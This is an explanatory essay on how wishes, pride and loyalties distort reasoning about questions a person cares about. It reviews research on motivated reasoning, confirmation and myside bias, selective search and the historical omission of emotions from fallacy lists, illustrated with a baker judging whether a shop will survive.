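# How to avoid cognitive biases when thinking about things one cares about emotionally

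## How caring about an answer distorts reasoning

People often reason less accurately about a question when they care which answer is true. Someone who hopes a lump is harmless, for example, tends to look at the evidence differently from someone with no stake in the answer. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. A wish or fear pulls a person's reasoning, usually without their awareness, toward a conclusion they want for reasons other than its truth. Motivated reasoning is a type of cognitive bias, a systematic error that tends to push judgements in the same direction each time, unlike carelessness, which can make them too high or too low.

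Suppose a person left a secure job to open a bakery, against a sibling's advice, and must now judge whether it will survive. The baker hopes it will, having put savings and long working days into it. Pride also encourages optimism, because opening the shop was the baker's own decision and closing it would look like proof of a mistake. Concluding that the bakery is failing would also mean conceding that the sibling was right. None of these motives affects how much bread the neighbourhood will buy. The sibling isn't neutral either, having a prediction of failure to defend.

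### Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias and myside bias

Writers on the subject use several overlapping terms, sometimes interchangeably. Confirmation bias means favouring evidence for what one already believes, whatever the cause. Myside bias means searching for, judging or producing arguments in favour of one's own position or side. In an ordinary week the baker may show confirmation bias because he or she believes the shop will survive, motivated reasoning because he or she wants it to, and myside bias after defending that belief at family dinners.

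Other cases show how these terms differ. An anxious baker who is convinced that the shop is doomed may take every quiet morning as further proof. This is confirmation bias, even though the baker hopes the shop will survive. If a supermarket then announces a new branch across the road, a baker who has never thought about how supermarkets affect bakeries may soon find reasons to expect more passing trade. That reasoning comes from a wish, since the baker had no earlier belief to confirm. Myside bias requires a position to defend, and it affects how people make arguments as well as how they weigh them. For example, a baker who believes the shop should stay open thinks of reasons for staying open faster than reasons against it.

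Seth Herd, who studied the brain basis of cognitive biases before turning to AI safety, treats motivated reasoning as one cause of confirmation bias. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Herd (2026) also describes a case where people have no apparent stake in the answer. In a well-known card puzzle, people must test a rule, for instance that any card showing a vowel has an odd number on its back. A card showing an even number could refute the rule, but across 228 experiments only about a quarter of people chose to turn it over. Herd thinks most of the error comes from association, because the rule mentions vowels and odd numbers and so brings those cards to mind.

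People who care about an answer still want to be right. Psychologists distinguish an accuracy goal, wanting to reach the correct conclusion, from a directional goal, wanting to reach a particular one. The distinction owes much to a theory Ziva Kunda published in 1990. The baker has both goals. A wrong forecast could cost a second year's savings, so the baker has reason to want the truth, but the hope, the pride and the quarrel are all reasons to want one particular answer.

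Bias also differs from fallacy, which is a recognised pattern of bad argument. "My sibling has never taken a risk, so the warning is worthless" is a fallacy because it attacks the adviser without addressing the advice. But the baker could avoid every fallacy and still go wrong by building sound arguments from a one-sided set of facts.

### Where the bias gets in

The baker has to word a search before seeing any evidence, and "how small bakeries succeed" will bring up different pages from "why small bakeries fail". Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked 768 people for their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine and nuclear energy, and then for the search term they would use to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. Most terms were neutral, with the share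 that leaned ranging from 9% on crime rates to 34% on the economic effects of coronavirus. Terms that did lean tended to follow the person's prior belief, meaning how likely the person thought a claim was before seeing new evidence. The correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.24 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. When 713 other people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% of them said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed.

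The wording of a search affects people's opinions by changing the results they see. In further experiments, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for phrases such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' opinions of nuclear energy differed by 1.39 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). That was the largest gap of the six topics; the smallest, on crime rates, was 0.29. But when people saw identical results about caffeine under different search terms, their beliefs did not differ.

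Psychologists have measured this distortion most thoroughly in how people choose what to read. In *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009) reported a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, covering 300 groups of participants. In the typical experiment, people stated an opinion or made a decision, then picked articles from a list of titles or abstracts, half of which supported their position. On average, they preferred the agreeable material by 0.36 of a standard deviation. Hart and colleagues convert this to an odds ratio of 1.92 and conclude that people are almost twice as likely to select agreeable information as disagreeable. Dolores Albarracín told the Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to seek out the other side about one time in three. The odds ratio comes from applying a formula to the 0.36, not from counting the articles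 people chose, but later writers have read it as a count. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, for example, equates it with 1.92 supporting items sought for every opposing one.

The preference for welcome information varied in ways that matter to the baker. It was 0.51 on issues tied to people's lasting values and 0.24 on others. It was 0.42 among people strongly committed to their view, and it was larger when confidence was low (0.45) than when it was high (0.23). If that pattern carries over, a baker with private doubts will avoid bad news more than a confident one. The preference was similar whether the issue had real consequences for the person (0.39) or not (0.35). It reversed, to −0.39, when unwelcome information was more useful for the task than welcome information, as when people had to prepare for a debate, though that figure comes from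 only 11 groups. The preference was smaller for questions about business and organisations (0.20), but these included invented cases such as whether to renew a store manager's contract. A bakery funded with the baker's own savings is probably closer to the personal questions, where the figure was 0.36.

People tend to rate evidence more highly when it favours their side. Researchers test this by giving people information that is identical except for the side it favours. In a 1979 study, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment fictitious research on whether executions deter murder. The methods were the same whatever the results, yet people rated the research as better when its results suited them. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) pooled 51 such experiments with 18,815 Americans. The average correlation between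 how well the information suited people's side and how highly they rated it was 0.245, and it was almost the same for liberals (0.235) as for conservatives (0.255). Herd estimates that an effect of this size changes people's ratings by roughly 8 to 16%, such as from 3.5 to 4 on a seven-point scale.

There are reasons to be cautious about that average. Ditto and colleagues calculate that the true effect in a comparable study could lie anywhere from about zero to 0.49. The effect was 0.139 in unpublished studies and 0.266 in published ones, so the published research may overstate it. All the experiments were about politics. And someone with good grounds to believe in deterrence might reasonably be suspicious of a study that found no deterrent effect. Ditto and colleagues admit that this explanation is very hard to rule out entirely.

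Memory seems to add less bias. An earlier meta-analysis by Alice Eagly and colleagues found that people remembered agreeable information better by 0.23 of a standard deviation, but Hart and colleagues caution that poor methods in the older studies inflated this estimate. Some experiments find no difference, and in others people remember the opposing material better. Remembering it better doesn't necessarily make them fairer. Herd suspects that people may retain the most irritating argument against them instead of the best one. For example, the baker may forget what the sibling said about rent but remember the remark about playing shop perfectly.

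Finally, the baker has to decide when to stop looking. Suppose the baker reads reports on the local trade one at a time, each equally likely to be encouraging or discouraging, and stops as soon as the encouraging ones are ahead. The baker will stop within ten reports about three times in four. Even if the baker read every report fairly and counted them correctly, the encouraging ones lead by exactly one, which is weak evidence. The trouble starts later, when the baker remembers having looked into the matter and found it fine. Herd calls this "motivated stopping", a term borrowed from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and suspects that it is a major factor on complicated questions, but gives no measurement of it.

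### How modest biases could add up

Most of these effects are modest on their own. Herd argues that they become serious in combination, because each stage supplies the material for the next. The baker chooses some reports, judges only those, and remembers only some of them. Herd had disputes about the risks of AI in mind, but the model would apply to any question that takes many steps to answer.

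It uses Bayes factors, the standard measure of the strength of evidence. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds. Suppose the baker thinks survival and failure are equally likely, which is odds of 1 to 1. A hotel then places a standing order, which is twice as likely to happen to a shop that will survive as to one that will fail. The Bayes factor is 2, so the odds become 2 to 1, and the chance of survival rises from 50% to 67%. Herd represents each bias as another such factor, as if the person had seen evidence that does not exist.

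Herd works out four cases, from a very careful person to one in an echo chamber. The column headed "careful evidence selection" describes somebody who makes a point of reading both sides but is attached to a favourite way of framing the question and pays little attention to motives. Herd gives this person factors of 1.25 for framing, 1.1 for choosing evidence, 1.12 for judging it and 1.1 for remembering it:

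1.25 × 1.1 × 1.12 × 1.1 ≈ 1.69

People also get evidence through friends, colleagues and experts, whom they choose partly for sharing their views and who have their own biases. Herd therefore counts the same four factors a second time for the social circle, squaring their combined value of 1.69 to get 2.86.

The biases will not always push in the same direction, so Herd scales the total down to 2.30, using a guessed correlation of 0.7. If a baker's unbiased estimate would have been an even chance that the shop survives, the biases raise it to odds of 2.30 to 1, or about 70%. In the other columns, an even chance becomes 58% for a very careful person, 86% for a typical one and 97% for a motivated person in an echo chamber.

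The figures in the table follow the rule 1 + 0.7 × (B − 1), where B is the total Bayes factor, although Herd's post describes multiplying the total by 0.7. Multiplying would give 2.00 and a belief of 67%. The table's rule makes more sense, because multiplying would change an unbiased person's factor from 1 to 0.7, tilting them against their own opinion.

### How much the model can bear

Herd presents the numbers as order-of-magnitude estimates, defends only the claim that biases compound, and notes that no study has measured their combined effect. Herd calls the largest factor in the worked column, the 1.25 for framing, a "pure wild guess". Removing it at both the personal and social levels lowers the adjusted total from 2.30 to 1.59 and the baker's belief from 70% to 61%. Counting everything twice for the social circle is also a guess, made after a search found little usable research.

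The 0.7 is not based on a measurement either, and the nearest research does not supply one. Teovanović and Berthet's *On a generality of confirmation bias* describes it as unclear whether confirmation bias is a single thing or a loose name for several separate tendencies. *A common factor underlying individual differences in confirmation bias* (Berthet, Teovanović and de Gardelle, 2024) reports a tendency shared, at least to some extent, across different tasks. Such research looks at differences between people, testing whether someone prone to one form of the bias is also prone to the others. Herd's model depends instead on how often one person's biases push in the same direction on the same question. The baker's might do so nearly always, since hope, pride and the quarrel all favour the same answer, even if the baker is no more biased than average at any single stage.

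A more basic problem is that Herd treats the 1.92 from Hart and colleagues, which describes what people choose to read, as a Bayes factor. Herd's "typical thinker" differs from the careful selector only in that the factor for choosing evidence rises from 1.1 to 1.9 and its social counterpart from 1.1 to 2, so the whole jump from about 70% to 86% depends on this conversion. How far the reading moves people depends on how many arguments they read, how strong each one is, and whether they allow for having chosen them.

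Suppose the baker reads ten arguments, each with a Bayes factor of 1.5 for its own side, and arguments for survival outnumber those against by 1.92 to 1. On average, that makes about 6.6 arguments for and 3.4 against, a surplus of 3.15. A baker who simply adds them up multiplies the odds of survival by 1.5 to the power of 3.15, or about 3.6, which turns an even chance into 78%. At the same selection ratio, twenty such arguments would multiply the odds by about 13, and ten weak ones, with Bayes factors of 1.1, by only 1.35.

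If a baker has read more encouraging articles than discouraging ones because they went looking for encouragement, the surplus isn't evidence about the bakery. A baker who remembers searching this way need not change their view at all. It makes more sense for them to consider how good a case each side could make, regardless of how many articles they read.

Readers do not seem to make this correction in full. Leung and Urminsky told people to search for "nuclear energy is good", and the results swayed them even though they could see that the phrase was one-sided. In *Hedonism as a motive for information search*, people who sought out pleasantly slanted information formed more optimistic beliefs, and held them with more confidence than people whose information was less slanted and more accurate. Those ten arguments would probably push a real baker by more than zero but less than the full 3.6.

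## Why lists of biases and fallacies leave out feelings and loyalties

A baker who wanted to guard against these distortions might look up a list of biases and fallacies. Many of the errors on it would apply to the bakery, but few entries would mention hope, pride or a quarrel with a sibling. Writers on reasoning have known since antiquity that feelings affect judgement, but most of them chose to discuss feelings separately.

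### Emotion and fallacy in the older books

In *Rhetoric*, a book on persuasion from the fourth century BCE, Aristotle defined emotions as feelings that change people in ways that affect their judgements. Someone who feels friendly towards an accused man thinks he has done little wrong, while someone who feels hostile thinks the opposite. Aristotle also described people in a position very close to the baker's, who are eager for something pleasant and have good hopes of it. They think that it will certainly happen and will be good for them, while people who are indifferent or annoyed do not. He wanted speakers to be able to produce such states in an audience, so he explained the state of mind each emotion involves, whom people feel it towards and on what grounds.

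Aristotle's list of fallacies is in a different book, *On Sophistical Refutations*, and contains none of this. It has thirteen fallacies, six that depend on language, such as ambiguity, and seven that do not. One of the seven is treating "if A, then B" as "if B, then A". For example, rain makes the ground wet, so people who see wet ground conclude that it has rained. The baker makes the same mistake by reasoning that successful bakeries have queues on Saturdays, this bakery has a queue on Saturdays, and so it must be a success.

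Aristotle argued that all thirteen fallacies on his list breach the definition of a refutation, which is a proof that contradicts what the other person has asserted. The definition covers whether the conclusion follows from the premises and whether both people are talking about the same thing, among other requirements. It has no clause about anyone's state of mind, so an emotion cannot breach it. Later in *Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle described provoking anger as a debating tactic. Agitated people are less able to protect themselves, and a debater can provoke them by making a show of wanting to cheat. On this account, anger makes a person more likely to miss a fallacy but is not itself a fallacy.

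The division between the two books is imperfect. Elsewhere in the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle counted indignant language among the sham arguments, because a prosecutor who flies into a passion makes the defendant seem guilty without proving anything. Even there, the fault is the missing proof, and the person who goes wrong is a listener persuaded by someone else, whereas the baker is both persuader and listener.

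Francis Bacon, the English philosopher and statesman, did include feelings in his list of errors. *The New Organon* (1620) sorts the mind's mistakes into four groups of "idols" and places the influence of the will and the emotions among those common to all people. Bacon wrote that "what a man had rather were true he more readily believes". In his account, people reject difficult things out of impatience, sober things because they narrow their hopes, and the lessons of experience out of pride. He thought emotions affect the understanding in countless ways, some of them imperceptible.

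### Mill's reasons for leaving feelings out

John Stuart Mill gave the fullest defence of this omission. In *A System of Logic* (1843), he divided the sources of error into intellectual and "moral" ones, and classified only the intellectual ones. The moral sources were bias and indifference to the truth. Mill thought the most common bias came from people's wishes, but that strong passions made people almost as likely to believe unwelcome things. Timid people, for example, believe a statement more readily the more it alarms them.

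Mill accepted that moral causes of error, such as wishes, are the most powerful ones for most people, but he excluded them because he thought they act only indirectly. He compared them to what doctors of the time called the predisposing causes of a disease, which make a person vulnerable, as distinct from the exciting causes, which set it off. He argued that nobody can believe something merely by wanting to, without even apparent evidence, so a wish has to work by making poor evidence look good. It leads a person to avoid the work of rigorous inquiry, give welcome evidence more attention and look for reasons to believe what they want. Mill concluded that somebody who could recognise every kind of bad evidence would be safe from even the strongest bias, so a complete list of intellectual errors would also cover the errors that start in feelings.

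His own list had five classes: wrongly accepting claims as self-evident, and errors of observation, generalisation, deduction and confusion. In an error of confusion, the meaning of a term shifts partway through an argument. In the bakery example, noticing busy Saturdays but overlooking empty Tuesdays is an error of observation, and assuming the whole year will be as good as December is an error of generalisation.

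Mill's own description of bias suggests a gap in his argument. A list of bad arguments protects only people who apply it evenly. Suppose the baker has heard ten bad arguments that the shop will survive and ten that it will fail, and can find the flaw in any argument he or she checks. If the baker checks three of the welcome arguments and nine of the unwelcome ones, seven bad arguments for survival remain and only one for failure. A baker with no skill at finding flaws would have kept ten on each side. So knowledge of fallacies can make a biased person's conclusions more lopsided. Mill could correctly reply that such a baker is not on guard against all bad evidence, but then the protection depends on what the baker wants to check, which the list does not cover.

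### Errors that need no wish

Modern lists of cognitive biases draw heavily on the work of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on heuristics, the mental shortcuts people use to judge quantities and probabilities. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) stated that the biases it described did not come from motivational effects such as wishful thinking. In one experiment, the two psychologists spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% for people who started from 10 and 45% for people who started from 65. Paying for accuracy did not reduce this effect, which is called anchoring.

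Tversky and Kahneman could explain even excessive optimism about plans without mentioning hope. A plan usually needs several things to go right, and people overestimate the chance that all of them will. In a study by Maya Bar-Hillel, most people would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red than on drawing one once from a bag that was half red. The first bet wins 48% of the time and the second 50%. Suppose the bakery's survival depends on seven things, including the lease, the oven and the hotel's order, and each has an independent 90% chance of going well. The chance that all seven go well is also 48%. Someone with no stake in the bakery might still estimate it much higher, because people start from the 90% and adjust down too little.

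These findings show that people can make such errors without wishing for anything, but they are much weaker evidence of what happens when people do have a wish. The payments gave participants in the wheel experiment a reason to be accurate, but presumably none of them cared whether the African share of the United Nations was large or small. The baker, by contrast, has both an accuracy goal and a strong directional goal.

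### One wish under many names

Later writers have collected far more biases than Tversky and Kahneman described. Wikipedia's list has long had separate sections for biases in belief and decision-making, social biases and memory biases. The Cognitive Bias Codex, a 2016 poster that John Manoogian III designed based on Buster Benson's categories, contains more than 180. Benson grouped them by four problems that mental shortcuts help people handle: too much information, not enough meaning, the need to act fast, and deciding what to remember. The baker's likely errors fall under three of these headings.

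| What the baker does | Usual name | Heading in the Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the monthly accounts unopened | Ostrich effect | Too much information |
| Reads mainly about bakeries that survived | Confirmation bias | Too much information |
| Expects the new seating area to be ready by spring | Planning fallacy | Not enough meaning |
| Dismisses a suggestion because the sibling made it | Reactive devaluation | Not enough meaning |
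| Credits good months to skill and blames bad ones on roadworks | Self-serving bias | Need to act fast |
| Keeps the shop open because of the savings already spent | Sunk cost fallacy | Need to act fast |

A single wish, to have been right about leaving the job, could produce all six errors, but the Codex doesn't connect them. A baker who worked through its entries one at a time might correct the planning fallacy while the same wish kept producing the other five. Listing the errors separately is partly justified, because each can also occur without the wish. The baker may leave the accounts unopened because of exhaustion, and the seating area may run late for the reason Tversky and Kahneman gave.

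Keith Stanovich and colleagues sorted biases by the kind of failure in thinking behind them. In their taxonomy, people go wrong because they settle for an easy answer, because they fail to override a gut response, because they lack a useful rule, such as a rule of probability, or because they have picked up a harmful idea. This gets closer to causes than the Codex does. But a hopeful baker could settle for an easy answer because it was the welcome one, and the category would be the same as for someone who was merely lazy. (Stanovich later singled out myside bias as an unusual case, since it has little connection with intelligence.)

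Lists of fallacies include a few entries about feelings, such as the appeal to pity and the appeal to fear. These mostly describe ways to sway an audience, so they are less useful to someone who is thinking alone and is already frightened or hopeful.

### How good the reasons for the omission are

A fallacy is a flaw in an argument, whatever the motives of the person making it. If the sibling points out that the rent has risen by a fifth while sales have stayed flat, the strength of that argument depends on the rent and the sales, not on whether the sibling raised it out of concern or spite. A logic textbook can therefore leave motives out and lose very little. The same reasoning doesn't justify leaving them out of lists of biases, because a bias is a tendency in the person who is reasoning.

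Guessing at motives is also a poor way to argue. C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining what led them to the error. The baker does this by telling the sibling "you just want me to fail", and the sibling does it by answering "you just can't admit it". Neither remark bears on whether the bakery makes money. Looking for motives in one's own thinking can still be useful. The baker has reason to recheck a forecast that hope may have shaped, even though the hope is not evidence that the shop will fail.

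Psychologists also had practical reasons to study problems in which people had no stake. An experimenter who wants to demonstrate an error needs to know the correct answer, which is easy with marbles in a bag and hard with a question such as whether a particular shop will survive. People who have a stake in a question usually have prior beliefs about it as well, so it is hard to tell whether the stake or the beliefs distorted their judgement. Ditto and colleagues ran into this problem with their political experiments. Problems without stakes gave cleaner results, so researchers understandably relied on them. As a result, lists built from such experiments give the most coverage to errors people make on questions they care little about.

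### Lists that give motives a place

Lists of biases do cover feelings and loyalties to some extent. Wikipedia's list and the Codex both include self-serving bias and in-group bias, the tendency to favour one's own group. Charlie Munger, the investor and longtime business partner of Warren Buffett, gave motives much more prominence. His list of 25 tendencies behind human misjudgement begins with the effect of rewards and punishments, continues with liking and disliking, and includes envy and the denial of painful facts. The final entry is the tendency for several of the others to push in the same direction at once, with extreme results. Munger drew on wide reading and a career of watching businesses go wrong, so the list reflects his concerns and doesn't measure how much each tendency matters.

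Analysts who build forecasts out of other people's estimates have to think about motives, because an expert who supplies a figure may want the project to go ahead. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, wrote for such analysts and complained that researchers had largely ignored motivational biases. They define these as cases in which the desirability of an event, an outcome or a choice influences a judgement, whether or not the person knows it. Their table lists five:

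- a feeling for or against an option that colours the estimates
- a desire to confirm one's belief
- raising the probability of a welcome event
- excessive caution about a harmful one
- shading the figures in favour of a preferred choice

Their evidence for these is uneven, and for the last they found only anecdotes.

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt also sort biases by how hard they are to correct. They consider twelve cognitive biases and all five motivational biases difficult to correct. Another nine entries are easy, because an analyst can show people the logic or break the task into parts. These judgements come from a literature review, not from a test comparing the groups. The two also label every motivational bias an association-based error, meaning one that arises from automatic mental associations. So although they list motivational biases in a separate table, they still treat motives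 as working through ordinary mental processes, much as Mill did.

They classify confirmation bias as motivational, although people in the card puzzle look for confirming cards without caring about the answer. They classify the sunk cost error as cognitive and easy to correct, because the analyst can leave past spending out of the calculation even if the client still feels attached to it. The baker could do this by comparing future income with future costs. But somebody has to estimate future income, and a hopeful baker may raise the estimate until the shop looks worth keeping. The calculation can therefore remove the sunk cost error without changing the motive behind it.

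Because logic doesn't stop people from wishing for a particular answer, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt mostly recommend consulting several experts with different points of view. They also suggest a hypothetical bet. An expert gives an estimate that the true value is equally likely to be above or below, and the analyst offers the same prize for betting correctly on either side. The expert should have no preference, but they report that most strongly prefer one side and are then easily persuaded to move the estimate.

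### Two attempts to unify the lists

Other psychologists have tried to shorten the lists by finding what the entries have in common. Oeberst and Imhoff (2023), in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, trace 17 biases to six beliefs that people hold by default:

- "My experience is a reasonable reference." This leads people to overestimate how many others share their opinions, for example.
- "I make correct assessments of the world." People who disagree must therefore be biased.
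- "I am good." Successes come from skill, and failures come from circumstances.
- "My group is a reasonable reference." People treat their own group as the typical case.
- "My group is good." People excuse bad behaviour by members of their own group and hold it against outsiders.
- "People's attributes (not context) shape outcomes." A failed decision must have come from a bad decision-maker.

On this account, each bias combines one of these beliefs with a general habit of handling information to fit what one already believes. The belief is "I am good" when the baker blames a bad month on roadworks, and "I make correct assessments" when the baker decides that the sibling must be jealous.

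Oeberst and Imhoff accept that motivation may amplify every bias on their list, but they deny that any of them requires it. People have ordinary grounds for trusting their own judgement, because they are usually right about everyday matters, such as where they left the keys, and many of their mistakes never come to light. They have no such direct access to other people's experience, so they trust others less. Oeberst and Imhoff explain loyalty in a similar way. If people believe that their own group is good, and merely lack that belief about other groups, they will favour their own without any desire to feel superior. Oeberst and Imhoff cite research in which people's self-esteem did not rise after they favoured their group, although it should have risen if they were trying to feel better about themselves.

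This explanation fits the anxious baker who is convinced that the shop is doomed. It is less convincing as an account of where the belief "I am good" comes from. People see plenty of evidence of their faults in everyday life, and a wish to think well of themselves would help explain why the belief survives. Even if none of the 17 biases requires a wish, a wish could still cause most of the bias in a case like the baker's, where it is strong.

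Dan Simon and Stephen Read published a different unifying explanation in the same year. They argue that people interpret information so that it all fits together as well as possible. This process can centre on a strong belief, an emotional state or a goal, and influence can run in both directions. A bad set of accounts may lower the baker's confidence, while that confidence makes the accounts look like a blip, until the two no longer clash. Oeberst, Mischkowski and Imhoff (2025) compare the two explanations in *Belief-Consistent Information Processing or Coherence-Based Reasoning*. They regard their own as a special case of Simon and Read's, in which the belief is strong enough to change how people interpret the evidence but hardly changes in response to it.

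In Simon and Read's account, emotion is one of several things that the rest of a person's thinking can adjust to fit. Emotion is not the root cause of the bias in either account. Under both, a person with no feelings about a question could still show the bias if they had a belief about it.

The belief-based account is simple partly because it uses the word "belief" very broadly. Oeberst and colleagues apply it to attitudes, stereotypes and even hypotheses that an experimenter has just given to a participant. They describe a study by Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner in which people took the role of prosecutor or defence counsel and then interpreted the same evidence to suit that role. Oeberst and colleagues attribute this to a belief that the role induced, but one could equally say that the participants had taken a side.

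Oeberst and colleagues predict that a borrowed belief of this kind will affect people only if it does not compete with a belief they already held. They acknowledge that one experiment challenges this prediction. Lars Hall and colleagues asked people political questions, secretly reversed some of their answers, and then showed them the altered answers as their own. Participants went on to explain and justify the opposite of what they had said. Oeberst and colleagues suggest that the participants may only have been trying to avoid looking confused or inattentive.

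### Why knowing the list protects so little

There is discouraging evidence on whether even a better-organised list would change how people think. Tversky and Kahneman observed that experienced researchers, including some with extensive training in statistics, made the same mistakes as everyone else when they judged intuitively. Training did help them avoid elementary errors such as the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of tails makes heads more likely. Oeberst and Imhoff cite much research in which people failed to correct a bias even though they knew about it, wanted to avoid it and had the opportunity. Their examples include people struggling to ignore evidence that a court has ruled inadmissible. They suggest that people rarely find an effective countermeasure by themselves. The baker, for instance, may know about self-serving bias and still not know how much to lower the forecast.

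People also tend to apply the list to others. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this the bias blind spot in 2002. In their research, people who read descriptions of several biases rated themselves as less susceptible than the average American. In another experiment, participants who had rated themselves better than average on various qualities then read that people tend to do this. Most still said their ratings had been accurate or too modest.

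Some of those people could have been right, since plenty of people must be less biased than average. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich compared what people said about their own biases with how they did on standard reasoning problems. People without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases. The blind spot was no smaller, and if anything slightly larger, among people with higher cognitive ability. The problems were classic laboratory ones, though, so the results do not show how large the blind spot would be when someone's savings and pride were at stake.

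Pronin's explanation is that people judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by looking inward, where they find no intention to be unfair. A baker who looks inward for motivated reasoning will usually find none either, even if the bias is severe. Oeberst and Imhoff attribute the blind spot to the belief that one's own assessments are correct. Either way, a baker who has learned the list can use it against everyone else, dismissing the sibling's warning as pessimism bias and the accountant's as loss aversion, while the baker's own forecast still feels like a plain reading of the facts.

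## The view that wishes and fears steer reasoning

The most intuitive explanation for this kind of bias is that wishes and fears cause it. On this view, the baker's hope leads to the selective reading and generous forecasts. Many psychologists turned against the idea in the 1970s. They pointed out that people may reach flattering conclusions simply because those conclusions fit what they already believed, and that almost every experiment allowed either explanation. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) replied that both sides had neglected to ask how a wish could change a conclusion.

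### Why people need reasons for what they want to believe

Kunda, like Mill, starts from the claim that people cannot believe something merely because they want to. In her account, they try to be rational and accept a welcome conclusion only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. The wish affects what they use to build that case.

A baker who hopes the shop will survive searches memory for evidence that it will, and recalls last Saturday's queue and the hotel's order. The baker may also combine things they know into a new theory, for example that people who can get up at four every morning succeed in this trade. Even rules of reasoning come to mind selectively. After a bad month, the baker remembers that one month proves very little, but they didn't think of this after a good month. Everything in the resulting case may be true. It seems objective because the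 baker doesn't notice that they would have recalled other facts and rules if they had wished for something else.

Rasyid Sanitioso, Kunda and Geoffrey Fong tested whether wishes affect what people remember. They led some students to believe that introversion was an advantage and others that extraversion was, then asked them all to recall their own past behaviour. The first group recalled more examples of introverted behaviour than the second, and recalled them faster. But whatever they had been led to believe, extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than introverts did.

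In another experiment, people built a justification for what they wanted to believe. William Klein and Kunda had participants watch a man get a perfect score on a history quiz. Some expected him to be their partner in a later game, and others expected him to be their opponent. The future opponents rated his ability lower, thought luck mattered more in the quiz, and thought the average student was better at it. They still rated him above average, because a perfect score is hard to explain away. The experimenters assigned these roles, so earlier beliefs cannot explain the difference between the groups.

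The bias may not appear when people have too little information to reason from. In several studies, people who expected to date or work with someone liked that person more than they otherwise would have. Allen Omoto and Eugene Borgida did not find this among white men who expected to date a white woman but knew only trivial things about her, such as her taste in food and colours. Kunda's explanation is that these details gave the men no way to justify liking her more. If so, the baker is more likely to reason with bias about a complicated set of accounts than about a simple one.

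The best evidence that feelings are involved comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions clash with their beliefs or their view of themselves. People who freely agree to argue for something they oppose tend to oppose it less afterwards. When Joel Cooper, Mark Zanna and Peter Taves gave people a tranquilliser to suppress the agitation this causes, their attitudes did not change. The tranquilliser might also have dulled their thinking, but other experiments found a smaller shift when people merely blamed their agitation on something else, such as a pill. If people were only drawing conclusions from prior beliefs, it is hard to see why suppressing their agitation or changing what they blamed it on should matter.

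Kunda thought there was strong evidence that wishes affect conclusions, but she called the case that they do so through a biased search of memory "by no means ironclad".

### Health risks and coffee drinkers

In Kunda's best-known test, from 1987, participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. This difference alone doesn't show that wishes affected their reasoning, since heavy consumers may have had other reasons to think caffeine safe. Kunda therefore also looked at men, who presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine but nothing to fear from the article. Heavy and light consumers did not differ in this way among the men, or among women when the article described the health risks as less serious.

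The comparison is valid only if men and women who drink a lot of coffee believe the same things about it. The results of a follow-up by Bonnie Sherman and Kunda are harder to explain by differences in belief. Participants read about a study in which caffeine either worsened a serious disease or slowed it. The first version threatened people who consumed a lot of caffeine, and the second threatened those who consumed little. In both cases, the threatened readers were less persuaded, listed fewer strengths in the study's methods, and rated the methods as less sound. They could still tell the stronger parts of the study from the weaker ones, but they gave all of them less credit.

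The same research found an effect on memory. People who had read that caffeine was harmful reported consuming less of it recently than people who had read that it was good for them.

### "Can I believe this?" and "Must I believe this?"

According to Thomas Gilovich, a psychologist at Cornell University, people ask "Can I believe this?" about claims they like and "Must I believe this?" about claims they dislike. They need only some supporting evidence to answer yes to the first question, and any flaw in the evidence lets them answer no to the second. Almost every claim has some support and almost all evidence has a flaw, so people usually get the answer they want. A customer's remark that the neighbourhood is improving may be enough for them to accept a claim they like, while they can reject the accountant's forecast because it leaves out Christmas.

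A computer program shows how such a double standard could work. In *Hot Cognition*, Thagard and Kunda (1987) started with a program that generalized once it had enough examples. They added a simulated person called Sandra, who drinks coffee and wants to be healthy. Before accepting a claim such as "women who drink coffee get fibrocystic disease" (a condition of the breast), the program checks how the claim would affect Sandra's goals, then requires fewer examples for good news and more for bad news. If the evidence for an unwelcome claim is overwhelming, the program accepts it and then reconsiders how much the threatened goal matters. A baker might likewise accept that the shop is failing and then decide that owning one was never so important. The program shows that the theory is specific enough to run on a computer, but this falls far short of showing that people think this way.

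Peter Ditto and David Lopez published direct tests of this view in 1992. Decision Science News reproduces the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's account of one experiment, in which people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards, each with a piece of information about him. They could stop whenever they had made up their minds. The information was unflattering. People who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something good, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

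In another experiment, people put saliva on a strip of paper that supposedly tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The experimenters told some that the strip would turn green if they were healthy, and others that it would turn green if they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People who wanted it to turn green waited much longer before accepting the result. Earlier studies of a similar invented deficiency had found that people who tested positive thought the condition less serious and the test less accurate than people who tested negative did. Kunda noted that this could be reasonable, because students usually expect to be healthy and a surprising result deserves more suspicion.

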